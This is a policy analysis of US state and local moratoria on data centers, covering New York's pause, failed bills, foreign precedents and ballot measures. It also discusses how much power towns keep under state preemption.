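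Because the pause has a fixed end, developers know when permits should resume. But if legislators don't agree on terms by July, Kotek would have to extend the pause or let DEQ issue permits under the old rules. Oregon's separate halt to property tax breaks for new data centers in enterprise zones lasts until 90 days after the 2027 session ends, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026), so a long session would extend it automatically.

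A state could end a moratorium when its new rules take effect, but no later than a set date. The deadline would give officials a reason to finish the rules and let developers plan for the longest possible pause.

### Two projects under the four measures

Two hypothetical data centers, one 30 MW and one 60 MW, each have town approval but still need a discretionary state air permit for their generators. Neither developer has started construction, and both apply for the permit just after the moratorium begins.

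| Measure | Minimum size | End of the pause | 30 MW project | 60 MW project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's executive order | 50 MW | When the state finishes its impact statement | Goes ahead | Waits, with no fixed end |
| New York's act, if signed | 20 MW | One year after it takes effect | Waits a year | Waits a year |
| Maine's LD 307, if it had become law | 20 MW | November 2027 | Waits | Waits |
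| Oregon's permit pause | None reported | July 2027 | DEQ drafts the permit, then stops | DEQ drafts the permit, then stops |

Only New York's executive order treats the two projects differently. It allows a 30 MW data center, which uses as much electricity as about 24,000 homes. That may be reasonable if the state's main concern is the grid, since 30 MW is small compared with the roughly 12,000 MW of data center requests that the order cites. Neighbors worried about noise or diesel exhaust may see little difference between 30 MW and 60 MW.

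If the 60 MW developer cut its project to 49 MW, the executive order would no longer apply to it, but the other three measures would. If it kept all 60 MW but needed only a registration from DEC, it could go ahead under the order but would have to wait under the act.

If the 30 MW developer started building in New York and later wanted to add another 30 MW, the expanded site would exceed the executive order's threshold. If the pause were still in force, DEC would have to set aside any discretionary permit for the expansion. A developer that expects to grow may therefore be unable to use the exemption for small projects, even though its first building qualifies.

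### Why most other bills failed

By June 2026, legislators in 14 states had considered a moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute. Only the bills in Maine and New York passed. The table shows seven of the others.

| State | Minimum size | How long the pause would have lasted | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | None | Until December 2028 | Died without action |
| South Dakota | 50 MW | Until June 30, 2027 | Failed in a Senate committee |
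| Virginia | 1 MW | Until utilities met all grid connection requests, or July 2028 | Only introduced by June 8 |
| South Carolina | 5 MW | Until the legislature adopted an oversight framework | Only introduced by June 8 |
| Pennsylvania | 25 MW | Three years | Only introduced by June 8 |
| Minnesota | 100 MW | Until regulators submitted a report, and at least until July 2027 | Only introduced by June 8 |
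| Oklahoma | 100 MW | Until November 2029 | Only introduced by June 8 |

Power plant owners and data center developers opposed South Dakota's moratorium bill, which was defeated, WBUR reports. The governor also opposed it, telling senators that local governments were best placed to plan for data centers and that a statewide moratorium would hold back those that wanted a data center. Mills had the same concern about Jay, but she wanted an exemption for the town rather than no moratorium at all. The South Dakota bill's sponsor, Senator Taffy Howard, replied that citizens were asking for it and that its opponents were lobbyists, billion-dollar corporations and government officials.

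Bills in Georgia, Michigan and South Carolina would have barred local governments from approving data centers, while New York's act and order stop only state permits. A ban on local approvals is harder to avoid, because every large project needs at least one. It also gives local officials a stronger reason to fight the bill, including those who don't want a data center but want to make that decision themselves.

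South Carolina's bill would have ended the pause only when the legislature adopted a "comprehensive oversight framework", so legislators who opposed data centers could have prolonged the pause by blocking the framework. A legislator who wanted a short pause followed by clear rules would have had good reason to vote against the bill.

Modest bills could fail too. South Dakota's did, although it had the same 50 MW threshold as Hochul's order and would have lasted about a year. By June, a bill for a one-year moratorium in New Hampshire had not advanced past introduction. Cutting New York's pause from three years to one may have helped that bill, but the political setting probably mattered more. New York had thousands of megawatts of proposals and a well-organized campaign, with more than 60 groups submitting memos in support. Maine had little existing industry to defend.

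Some legislatures considered permanent rules on energy, water and transparency instead of a moratorium. A pause adds little if a state can agree on such rules quickly, but it may not be able to. Colorado's legislature, for example, couldn't agree on either regulation or tax breaks.

### Other governors and plans for 2027

Axios suggested in July that Hochul's order could become a model for other governors. Kotek's October letter is the closest match so far. Each governor acted through an environmental agency she already controlled, which was faster than waiting for a law but did not affect local permits.

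Elsewhere, governors have mostly used their powers over tax breaks, as in Ohio and Illinois. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois also planned talks with legislators, utilities, unions and the industry during the fall session, according to *Pritzker orders pause on new data center tax incentive agreements*, from the news aggregator Particle News. Ideas under discussion included a ban on nondisclosure agreements with local governments and a requirement that data centers pay for clean energy.

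A developer can still build during a pause on tax breaks if it pays the tax. The orders from Governor Shapiro in Pennsylvania and Governor Abbott in Texas are even milder, since they attach conditions to state support or penalize companies that don't report their water use.

Legislatures will take up the question again in 2027. Kotek, then running for re-election, told the September rally that she wanted Oregon's legislature to pass a full statewide moratorium, according to Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026). A law could cover projects that don't need a pollution permit and would settle whether the governor had the authority to act alone. Hochul plans to seek legislation on tax breaks and who pays for the grid, Davis Wright Tremaine reports. New York's session runs from January to June, so legislators may have to vote before the impact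 statement is finished.

A Virginia state senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium in October 2026, DCD reported. New Virginia laws usually take effect on July 1, so a three-year pause passed in the 2027 session would probably last until mid-2030. It would matter far more than Maine's because Virginia has many more data centers and its counties appear unable to declare their own moratoria.

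The proposal is unlikely to pass. Virginia's 2026 bill, which would have covered data centers as small as 1 MW, failed, and the same legislature kept the industry's sales tax exemption. Counties such as Loudoun, which gets almost a third of its revenue from data centers, also could lose much more from a long pause than Jay could have gained from one new project.

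## What do pauses achieve, and what do they cost?

Singapore, the Netherlands and Ireland all held back large data centers before any American state did, and all three ended up with new rules. The costs are harder to measure. Demand for data centers was growing almost everywhere during these pauses, so a building boom in a neighboring country may have had causes other than the pause.

### Three pauses abroad

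In 2019 Singapore stopped releasing state land for data centers and stopped allowing new data centers on state land that companies already leased. The government owns most industrial land, so it didn't need a law to impose a moratorium. By 2020, data centers used about 7% of the country's electricity.

Singapore announced the end of its pause in January 2022. That July it opened a competition for a small amount of capacity instead of going back to approving projects as they came in. Applicants needed a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or lower, meaning that the whole site could use at most 1.3 times as much electricity as its computers. In July 2023, four winners out of more than 20 applicants shared about 80 MW. Singapore had approved around 768 MW in roughly five years before the pause became public, or about 150 MW a year. In 2024 it promised at least 300 MW more.

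Singapore also offers the clearest sign that a pause can move projects elsewhere. According to *What New York’s Data Center Moratorium Means for the Wider US Market* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm DC Byte, the pause pushed capital toward Johor, across a causeway in Malaysia, and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Johor went from about 10 MW of data centers in 2021 to about 1,300 MW in 2024, including planned projects. Cheap land and power would have drawn some of these anyway, but a company in Johor could still serve customers in Singapore, so it gave up little by moving.

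The Dutch government acted faster, imposing a nine-month halt in February 2022 on data centers that covered more than 10 hectares (about 25 acres) and drew at least 70 MW. It exempted two northern municipalities where Google and Microsoft already had large campuses. The permanent rules confined hyperscale data centers to designated areas in those two municipalities. Smaller ones could still be built elsewhere, and data centers' share of Dutch electricity use rose from about 3% in 2021 to more than 4% in 2024.

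Meta gave up a very large data center project at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, in July 2022. The local council had approved it, but national politicians and many residents objected. Meta had announced a data center in Talavera de la Reina, Spain, that March, about a month after the Dutch pause began. Companies usually spend much longer than that choosing a site, so Meta was probably planning the Spanish project before the pause, even though the timing suggests that the pause pushed the investment to Spain.

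Ireland limited new data center connections without ever declaring a moratorium. In November 2021 its energy regulator told the grid operator to judge each new data center by its location, its ability to generate its own power and its willingness to cut demand when supplies ran short. The operator then indicated that it was unlikely to connect any more around Dublin before 2028. The regulator didn't publish a full connection policy until December 2025. New data centers must now provide generators or batteries that match their demand and, after a transition period, cover 80% of their annual use with additional Irish renewable electricity.

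In Ireland, companies that already had connection agreements kept expanding, and data centers' share of metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024. A limit on new connections can therefore take years to slow the growth in demand.

| Country | Length | Rules that followed | Building afterward | Signs of projects moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | About three years, and 18 months more to the first awards | Competition for capacity, with an efficiency standard | 80 MW awarded in 2023, at least 300 MW more promised | Strong growth in Johor and Batam |
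| Netherlands | Nine months | Hyperscale sites only in parts of two municipalities | Electricity use kept rising | Meta dropped one project, but the link to Spain is weak |
| Ireland | About four years around Dublin | Data centers must supply backup power and buy renewable electricity | Share of electricity rose from 14% to 22% | Some developers planned their own gas plants instead |

The Dutch pause was probably short because the government mainly had to decide where data centers could go. Ireland had to decide who would supply their power, and that took more than five times as long. New York is trying to settle a question much closer to Ireland's.

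### Two American pauses that ended

Most American pauses on AI data centers began in 2025 or 2026, so they have had little time to produce results. Two older pauses covered cryptocurrency mines, buildings full of computers that use a lot of power but don't need to be near customers.

Plattsburgh, a city in northern New York, has an allotment of cheap hydropower. In the winter of 2017–18, cryptocurrency miners helped push the city past that allotment, so it had to buy expensive power on the open market, and residents' bills rose. In March 2018 the council imposed an 18-month moratorium on new mines. It ended the moratorium early, in February 2019, after adopting rules on fire safety, noise and waste heat. In cold weather, for example, a mine could release only a fifth of its heat directly outdoors. State regulators separately let the city's utility charge miners for the extra power they made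 it buy.

The public utility district in Chelan County, Washington, also stopped accepting applications from cryptocurrency miners in March 2018. In April 2019, it replaced the pause with a special electricity rate, under which miners pay for grid equipment up front and take on more of the risk of changing power prices.

Both places wrote usable rules in about a year, but they owned their electric utilities, so they could deal with power costs that most towns can't control. Bitcoin's price also collapsed in 2018, which makes it hard to tell how many miners the new rules kept away.

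Officials who want to write noise or zoning rules can draw on existing guides. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) collects 17 of them from governments, researchers and advocacy groups. One from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, includes questions for developers and signs that a vaguely described "technology park" may be a data center. A town that uses these guides may need only a few months' pause to write its zoning rules.

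### New York's first five months

New York has mostly met its deadlines for the documents that had them. Governor Hochul's order gave Empire State Development 60 days to produce the community investment framework.

| Task | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Community investment framework | September 12, 2026 | Published September 15 |
| Technical conference on grid connections | December 31, 2026 | Held October 28 |
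| White paper on grid connections | February 12, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Report on water withdrawal rules | July 2027 | Not yet due |
| Environmental impact statement | None | Draft list of topics issued September 17 |

The last item matters most to developers because the pause ends only when the state finishes it. The Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, has issued a draft scope, which sets out what the study would examine. *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026) explains that the commission can revise the scope before preparing the statement. The review was still at the draft scope stage on December 1, according to *New York reviews AI data centers as report warns of a rush* (2026).

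Some supporters of the pause want the study to go more slowly. The commission first allowed 30 days for comments on the scope and then added two weeks, which moved the deadline to the day after the November election. State Senator Liz Krueger, Assemblymember Anna Kelles and 54 other legislators had asked for 120 days and five public hearings. A 120-day period starting on September 17 would have kept comments open until mid-January.

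They also disagree with the state about what the study covers. The draft lists noise, air pollution and water, so environmental groups went too far when they said at an October rally that it neglected them, as reported in readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026). A November letter from 24 groups made a better argument, that the state should study all the effects of data centers, not only those that follow from changing the rules for grid connections, according to readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026). Under the narrower approach, the state could examine how a new connection fee would affect water use without learning how much water a region can spare for data centers.

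The Sierra Club estimates that proposed gas plants serving US data centers directly could emit up to 510 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, three times its estimate for the emissions that grid-connected data centers would add by 2030. The figure assumes that developers build and run all the proposed plants as modeled, which is unlikely, but a study limited to grid connections could still miss much of the pollution. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, has also asked for a second technical conference, on renewable power. Speakers at the first assumed that fossil fuels would supply new data centers until sometime between 2035 and 2040, according to readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026).

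New York has had trouble finishing studies like this on time. At the October rally, the groups cited the state's review of fracking as the model for public participation. That review began in 2008 and ended in 2015 with a ban. A later two-year pause on some cryptocurrency mines that burned fossil fuels expired in November 2024, before the state had finished the environmental study. Developers have good reason to doubt that the data center study will take only a year.

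### Which projects stopped, went ahead or left?

The order stopped permits for many proposals, but few were close to construction. In May 2026, 51 large users, including factories as well as data centers, wanted to connect to New York's grid by 2030, with a combined demand of 12,670 MW. Only one was under construction, according to Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk Puts Dozens Of Projects*.

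The 500 MW Stream project in Genesee County is the most important test of New York's pause. In June, Mark Masse, who heads the county's economic development agency, said the project could have "shovels in the ground in a matter of weeks" once local governments approved it (WXXI News, *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers*, 2026). On the eve of Hochul's order, Plug Power, a hydrogen company, announced that it would sell Stream land at the site for $142 million. Plug Power's chief executive said afterward that the sale would still go ahead, with a final closing deadline in March (Ashley, *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers*, 2026). Compute Forecast's *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project* reports that Stream was still pursuing the project in early December. Completing the purchase would be fairly strong evidence that Stream expects to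 build despite the pause, but until then it can wait for more information about the rules.

TeraWulf, a data center company, also kept working on its plan for a former coal plant in Lansing and scheduled an open house for December 1. The site would start at 138 MW and could grow to 400 MW.

Blockfusion wants to start its Niagara Falls campus at 25 MW, but DC Byte expects the pause to apply because the whole campus would exceed 50 MW.

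There is much less evidence of projects leaving. Commercial Observer's *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* quotes several lawyers and a construction industry leader who expect developers to choose other states, but it names no project that has left. Brent Gilfedder, a lawyer at King & Spalding, asks why a company planning to start construction in the next two or three years would look for a site in New York now. Such losses would be hard to detect, because a company that never proposed a project in New York would have none to cancel.

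New York also had few large data centers before the pause. Commercial Observer, citing the research company Cleanview, reports nine operating sites with 205 MW, compared with 371 sites and 17,378 MW in Virginia. DC Byte counts 70 facilities in New York, so the two firms clearly include different things. The real estate company JLL ranks New York's commercial electricity prices second highest in North America. If developers build elsewhere next year, power prices may be a bigger reason than the moratorium.

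DC Byte expects the effects to depend on the customer. A company that needs fast connections to New York City is unlikely to leave over a one-year pause. An early project with no particular need to be in the state could move or be canceled. Most of the largest proposals are upstate, so they are probably in the second group, although cheap hydropower may keep a few of them in the state.

### Where the $10 billion figure came from

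Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) gave the best-known figure for the cost of New York's pause, $10 billion. The figure comes from Bisnow's June article on the legislature's bill. That article described it as the value of data center projects due by 2030 but did not name a source.

The $10 billion figure can't be the full cost of everything in the pipeline. Stream's project alone was expected to cost $11.2 billion, or $22.4 million per MW. At that price, $10 billion would buy only about 446 MW. DC Byte counts more than 2,000 MW in the committed and early stages in New York, which would cost about $45 billion at the same price. Cleanview's 9,797 MW would cost about $219 billion.

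One possible explanation is that the figure leaves out servers and other equipment. Virginia's auditors found that construction makes up about 20% of data centers' capital spending, and 20% of $45 billion is $9 billion. This is only a guess, but the answer depends heavily on which spending is counted.

"Halting" is also too strong, since the order postpones permits and much of the pipeline was still in early planning, as the July article acknowledges. Some of those projects would have failed anyway. Commercial Observer cites a finding that only 19% of power plants and storage projects that requested a grid connection between 2000 and 2019 were operating by the end of 2024, but that figure is a poor guide to how many data centers will drop out.

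After five months, nobody can fairly estimate how much investment New York has lost because of the pause, since that would require comparing what developers build there with what they would have built without it.

### The rush to file before a deadline

A moratorium can speed up the projects it is meant to stop if developers see it coming. Suppose a state announces in March that a one-year pause will start in June and exempt anyone with a complete application. A developer that had planned to apply for a 100 MW project in September could spend an extra $2 million to finish the application by June.

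At the lowest cost of delay used earlier, $60,000 per MW a month, waiting a year would cost the developer $72 million. Hurrying to apply is therefore worth the money even if the project has only a 3% chance of going ahead. Officials would receive a large number of hasty applications, many for projects that developers may never build, and would have to judge them all under the old rules.

Hochul's order gave developers little chance to do this, because it took effect on the day she signed it. The legislature's bill gives them more of a chance, because legislators passed it in June and it exempts any data center that has started construction by the day it becomes law. The order has since blocked state permits for most large sites, but a developer who already has permits for a 30 MW data center still has a reason to break ground before Hochul decides on the bill. Dalban reported on December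 2 that many upstate residents and environmental advocates want her to sign it.

The same problem can arise without a moratorium, since a developer may hurry to avoid stricter rules. A state writing rules without a pause can guard against this by announcing that they will apply to every project approved after the date of the announcement, though developers must then plan around rules they haven't seen.

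### Should a state pause while it writes the rules?

Dan Diorio, the Data Center Coalition's vice president for state policy, told The Colorado Sun that even a local moratorium "would send a signal that the area is closed for business", according to *Local policy patchwork adds to Colorado’s data center dilemma*, an opinion piece in Complete Colorado. The piece also claims that Colorado is losing projects to Wyoming, but names none. Singapore is better evidence for the coalition, since investment surged next door. But more than 20 groups of companies competed to return as soon as Singapore offered capacity, so they hadn't taken the pause as a permanent rejection.

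The central New York business group CenterState CEO accepts that the state needs strict terms but opposes a pause. In an editorial six days before Hochul's order, its chief executive, Rob Simpson, argued for enforceable rules on grid costs, the environment and community benefits (Simpson (2026), in *NY Doesn't Need a Moratorium to Say No to Data Centers*). He also made the less common suggestion of reserving some of each data center's computing power for local governments, universities and small businesses.

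Simpson argues that New York can bargain with the world's largest investors because it set environmental and community conditions for chipmakers. His main evidence is Micron, which is building a $100 billion chip factory near Syracuse. But the state was offering chipmakers up to $10 billion in tax credits over 20 years, and a company will accept many conditions for that much money. Hochul wants to end data centers' sales tax exemption, which would leave the state with less to offer them. Withholding permits gives the state another kind of leverage.

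The New York Building Congress' *Statement on New York State Imposing a Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) argues that a pause could raise household bills, because the grid needs new equipment anyway and fewer large customers would share the cost. Whether it would depends on what the state charges data centers, which is one of the things New York is using the pause to decide. Suppose a utility has to spend $100 million on old lines. If a data center pays $30 million and adds no costs, other customers owe $70 million. If it pays $40 million but requires another $50 million of equipment, they owe $110 million.

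Supporters say that rules written during a building rush arrive too late. One defender of New York's pause, quoted by Connect CRE, said it would stop "the rush to build first and answer questions later". El Paso is a strong example for supporters because its new policy came too late to cover Meta's project. Ireland is another because data centers with earlier agreements kept taking a larger share of its electricity.

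Even without a pause, local opposition may keep developers from building much faster. Connect CRE cites an estimate that such opposition stalled $130 billion of US projects in the first three months of 2026. Some land-use lawyers see the order as a way out of these fights. Cuddy & Feder, a New York law firm, calls moratoria potentially drastic but says this one at least leads toward rules that would eventually let large data centers go ahead.

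For a town that wants a data center, the choice comes down to how much better the terms would be and how likely the developer is to leave. At a 5% discount rate, receiving the same benefits a year later makes them worth about 5% less. If a town cares only about its average gain, it should be willing to accept the following risks:

| Increase in the town's net gain from better terms | Highest acceptable chance of losing the project because of a one-year pause |
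|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 47.5% |

If the rules would double what a town gains from a data center, a one-year pause is worthwhile even if the chance of losing the project is almost 50%. If they would improve the deal by only 10%, a 5% chance is too high. The longer the pause, the lower the risk of losing the project must be. With a three-year pause like Singapore's, a town would need terms about 16% better just to make up for the delay, even if the developer were certain to stay.

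## How much power would towns give up?

Under a statewide moratorium, the state decides for every town whether better terms are worth the risk of losing a data center. Some standard terms take that decision away from towns permanently, while others leave towns almost as free as they are now. How much power towns keep under standard terms depends on who can refuse a project, who can ask for more than the state's terms, and who receives the money.

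### From advice to full preemption

| Design | Example | Who can refuse a project | Who can ask for more | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State advice | New York's community investment framework | The town, if its zoning allows | The town | The town |
| Floor | Colorado's failed bill | The town | The town | The town, with grid costs paid to the utility |
| Standard terms a town may adopt | Pennsylvania's model ordinance | The town, under the terms it adopts | The town, at least until it adopts the terms | The town |
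| State approval with a local hearing | Michigan's state permits for solar farms | The state | The town can ask but can't insist | The town, with a legal minimum |
| Full preemption | West Virginia's HB 2014 | The state | The state | Mostly state funds, with 30% for the host county |

State advice neither reduces nor increases a town's power. Van Buren Township's zoning allowed Google's data center by right, so a state recommendation wouldn't have let the township refuse it.

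A floor removes only the power to accept less, although Colorado's bill would also have stopped towns from offering approval by right.

Under an opt-in system, each town chooses whether to adopt the state's standard terms. Pennsylvania's voluntary model ordinance is a simple version. A state could encourage towns to opt in by promising faster state permits in those that do. A month of delay may cost a developer $180,000 per MW in lost rent, so saving two months on a 100 MW data center could be worth $36 million. A town could then attract projects without cutting taxes. In return, it would probably have to stop asking for extras, since developers have little reason to value standard terms if the town can add to them later.

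When a state agency makes the decision, a town can still bargain if it has a formal role in the case. The Ingham County townships had no veto over their solar farm, but they won extra payments and screening in the settlement. A public hearing gives a town much less bargaining power, because the agency can approve the project despite every objection. New York's data center act would add a hearing and let towns keep their own approvals.

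### South Dakota protects local bans

In 2026 South Dakota's legislature rejected both a statewide moratorium and incentives for large data centers. It instead passed SB 135, which left local governments to decide whether to impose a pause, according to MultiState, a company that tracks legislation. Governor Larry Rhoden signed the bill (Route Fifty, *Data center restrictions signed into South Dakota law*, 2026).

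The law, formally the South Dakota Legislature's *Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens*, bars the state from preempting or limiting local power to regulate or prohibit data centers. It also sets statewide terms for data centers of 10 MW or more. Each must reimburse its electricity provider for all the costs it causes, including any that remain if it closes or cuts its demand. Before a data center opens, each local water provider must determine in writing whether the supply can support it. A state board can then limit the data center's water use, and must publish usage data from the operator's twice-yearly reports.

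South Dakota's SB 135 sets rules for power and water, which affect people well beyond one town, and leaves each town to decide whether to allow a data center. But it is an ordinary law, so a later legislature could repeal it. It also doesn't guarantee host towns any payment, and two towns that want the same data center can still underbid each other.

### West Virginia overrides local zoning

West Virginia did nearly the reverse with HB 2014, which legislators passed on April 12, 2025. The law lets the state's commerce secretary certify "high impact" data centers. *West Virginia Code §5B-2-21b* then bars counties and cities from applying their zoning, noise, lighting or land use rules to a certified center, requiring a local license or building permit, or inspecting the building. The developer must still follow the state building code and pay local taxes, service fees and utility charges.

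The legislature said it wanted the same rules throughout the state. It also wanted to attract data centers and the microgrids (small, separate power networks) that would supply them, according to The Intelligencer's *Site certification rules released for West Virginia's new data center microgrid law* (2025). Governor Patrick Morrisey promoted the bill as economic development. Local officials objected, and WV MetroNews (2025) quotes one critic complaining about changes made "in the 11th hour". Legislators revised the division of the tax money several times before passing the bill, according to The Observer's *Data Center Microgrid Bill Passes WV House & Senate* (2025).

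The final formula, in *West Virginia Code §11-6N-4*, divides the regular property tax on the value that a data center adds to its site. The last column assumes that this tax comes to $10 million a year.

| Recipient | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| State fund for reducing the personal income tax | 50% | $5 million |
| Host county | 30% | $3 million |
| All counties, by population | 10% | $1 million |
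| State economic grant fund | 5% | $500,000 |
| State electric grid fund | 5% | $500,000 |

The West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy's *West Virginia's New Data Center Law Takes Money and Power* (2025) objects that the state will take most of the property tax. The three state funds do get 60% of the amount the formula divides, but excess levies, which are property taxes on top of the regular rate, still go to the local bodies that impose them. If those levies raised another $5 million in the example, local bodies would receive at least $8 million of the $15 million total, or 53%. In a county with no excess levies, the host would get little more than its 30%.

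The formula gives a host town or school district no share of its own. The same policy group argues in *Five Ways HB 2014 Harms Communities Local Governments and Schools* (2025) that the state is taking money that school districts would otherwise have received. Pennsylvania leaves gas-producing areas 60% of its well fee after fixed deductions, about twice the host county's share in West Virginia.

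HB 2014 limits underbidding among counties by denying certified data centers PILOTs and tax increment financing, which sets aside a project's new tax revenue to pay for development. But a state could ban such deals and still let the host community keep the tax.

### Limits on contracts in Tennessee and Texas

A state can also leave a town's zoning alone and restrict the contracts that developers sign. Under the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1096* (2025), a company seeking a state economic development incentive can't sign an agreement that imposes conditions on its employment practices, benefits or operations, unless those conditions relate directly to its duties under the incentive. The World Resources Institute describes the law as a ban on local governments demanding community benefits agreements in return for incentives, but the bill's text restricts employers instead. Governor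 Bill Lee signed the bill on April 3, 2025, and it took effect that July, according to Plural Policy's *HB 1096* (2025).

A data center company with a state incentive might therefore be unable to promise residents that it will hire locally or run its generators only during the day. It could perhaps still pay for a park, since that wouldn't change how it operates. The law doesn't restrict what a company can promise if it takes no state incentive. It came as residents of West Tennessee were pressing Ford for such an agreement, according to WPLN, Nashville's public radio station.

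Tennessee's legislature has also let data centers generate their own electricity, for example with gas turbines, without state or local oversight, News From The States reports. Legislators failed to pass six other bills in 2026 that would have regulated data centers, while several local governments were asking for rules.

Columbia Law School says only that Texas law prescribes or limits how governments can use community benefits agreements. One specific limit is the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1449*, a 2017 law that bars local governments from charging fees on new construction to pay for housing. If construction workers pushed up rents in a Texas town, the town couldn't charge the data center's developer a fee to fund affordable apartments. The Texas Tribune reports that some cities and counties are instead putting restrictions on data centers into their incentive agreements. A town that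 does this may have to give up tax revenue to get a noise limit that another state would let it require.

Texas counties have even less power than cities, since they generally can't zone land. In May 2026, Hill County, south of Dallas, adopted a one-year moratorium outside its cities. A developer that had already bought land there sued for more than $100 million, and within weeks the county replaced the moratorium with a checklist for developers, according to MultiState. Tom Green County then dropped its own plans for a moratorium. A county the size of Hill, with 35,000 people, can't easily risk a lawsuit that large, even if it thinks it would win.

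### When a town wants to say yes

Preemption usually stops a town from refusing a project. Georgia's HB 1012 would have stopped towns from approving one. Carrier Management, in a list of state bills from Reuters, reports that it would have barred counties and cities from issuing permits for new data centers until March 1, 2027, except for approvals issued before July 1, 2026. (The Rockefeller Institute lists a Georgia pause lasting until December 2028, which may be another bill or a different version.)

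Suppose a Georgia county had spent a year negotiating with a developer and was ready to issue a permit on July 2, 2026. It would have had to wait eight months and risk losing the developer, even if every resident wanted the data center. If the county had issued the permit on June 30, the project could have gone ahead. South Carolina's bill would have gone further by also barring local governments from offering incentives until January 2028.

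A pause on state permits has much the same effect on a willing town, and Maine's governor objected to this in the case of Jay. Towns in Texas may also have had to wait. In August 2026, Governor Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers connecting to the state's grid, and MultiState says no project can go ahead until the audit is finished. MultiState calls this effectively a statewide pause, which would put Texas alongside New York and Oregon.

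### What voters have done

Voters who got a direct say on data centers in 2026 almost always chose to limit them. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, a Milwaukee suburb with a large data center project already under way, approved a restriction on future ones by 2,710 votes to 1,371, or 66%, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026). Under the measure, voters must approve special tax districts with a base value of at least $10 million or project costs above that amount, whatever the developer wants to build. This is narrower than the Federation of American Scientists' description, which says the measure requires voter approval for any tax incentive to a data center developer.

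Voters in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near downtown Los Angeles, went much further on June 2 and banned data centers completely. The official Los Angeles County result was 10,321 to 1,362, or 88% in favor (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). The widely reported figure of 86% comes from an early count (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). Only another public vote can lift the ban, so the city council can't offer an exception to a developer with a better proposal.

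On November 3, voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local data center contests, according to Ballotpedia's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also describes strong support for restrictions across 10 states.

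| November 3 measures | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Approved |
| Partial bans | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratoria, all in Maine | 3 | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval for certain projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements of support | 7 | Rejected |
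| Rezonings and other steps toward a data center | 6 | Rejected |
| Extra review of large projects, Harwood | 1 | Rejected |

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) overstates these results by saying that, outside Harwood, voters either banned data centers or halted all planned ones. Only 17 of the measures were bans, and nine had no legal force. In Perry, Ohio, for example, hyperscale developers can still seek certain tax incentives if they give the community a financial guarantee.

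Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, were the exception. They rejected, by 325 to 105, a measure that would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings for large developments. The measure wouldn't have affected the data center that Applied Digital is already building there. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that the mayor, Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, disputed that the vote was a simple referendum on data centers. Miklian, who counted 42 questions with no exceptions, evidently left Harwood out or classified it differently.

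Mahoney reports that more than half of the November measures began as citizen initiatives. The measures therefore probably overrepresent places where residents already objected to a project. Even so, voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected all four rezonings on the ballot, and all seven non-binding statements of support failed.

The votes also show that a town's officials and its residents may want different things. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The council can still negotiate with a developer, but it can't promise that the project will go ahead. Some developers will avoid that risk, while others may offer residents more to win the vote.

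Voters can't always hold a referendum on local data center zoning. In Frederick County, Maryland, residents wanted one on the county council's decision to set aside 2,614 acres for data centers. Maryland's Supreme Court blocked it because zoning ordinances there aren't subject to referendums, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### Opinion polls

National polling suggests that opposition extends well beyond the places that voted. A Gallup poll found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centers in their communities, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* appears to describe the same poll, and reports that nearly half are strongly opposed and that people are more willing to accept a gas plant, wind farm or nuclear plant nearby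 than a data center.

MultiState reports that people aren't strongly opposed to data centers in general, but that most would oppose one within three miles of home. This difference helps explain why local moratoria have passed more easily than statewide ones. If every community near a proposed site could refuse, a state might have trouble placing data centers that most of its residents would accept somewhere else. But people who oppose a nearby data center may still want the state, rather than the town, to make the rules.

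### Should the town or the state decide?

Residents live with a data center's noise, traffic and appearance, which is a good reason to let them refuse it. They may also know things that a state agency doesn't, such as which road floods or where trucks would pass a school. But local judgment can be wrong. One official told the Federation of American Scientists that the national movement against data centers was "largely misinformed", and that establishing basic facts now took up most of the official's time.

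Associations of local governments generally defend local power. The Michigan Townships Association opposed the state's 2023 wind and solar law. The National League of Cities has argued that a state should override local law only for a substantial state interest, and as narrowly as possible. That position isn't specific to data centers, but South Dakota's rules on power and water would meet that standard more easily than West Virginia's ban on local noise limits. State legislators make a similar argument about Congress. When the US House proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, the National Conference of State Legislatures warned that the ban would get around states' authority over data center permits, according to Center for American Progress Action.

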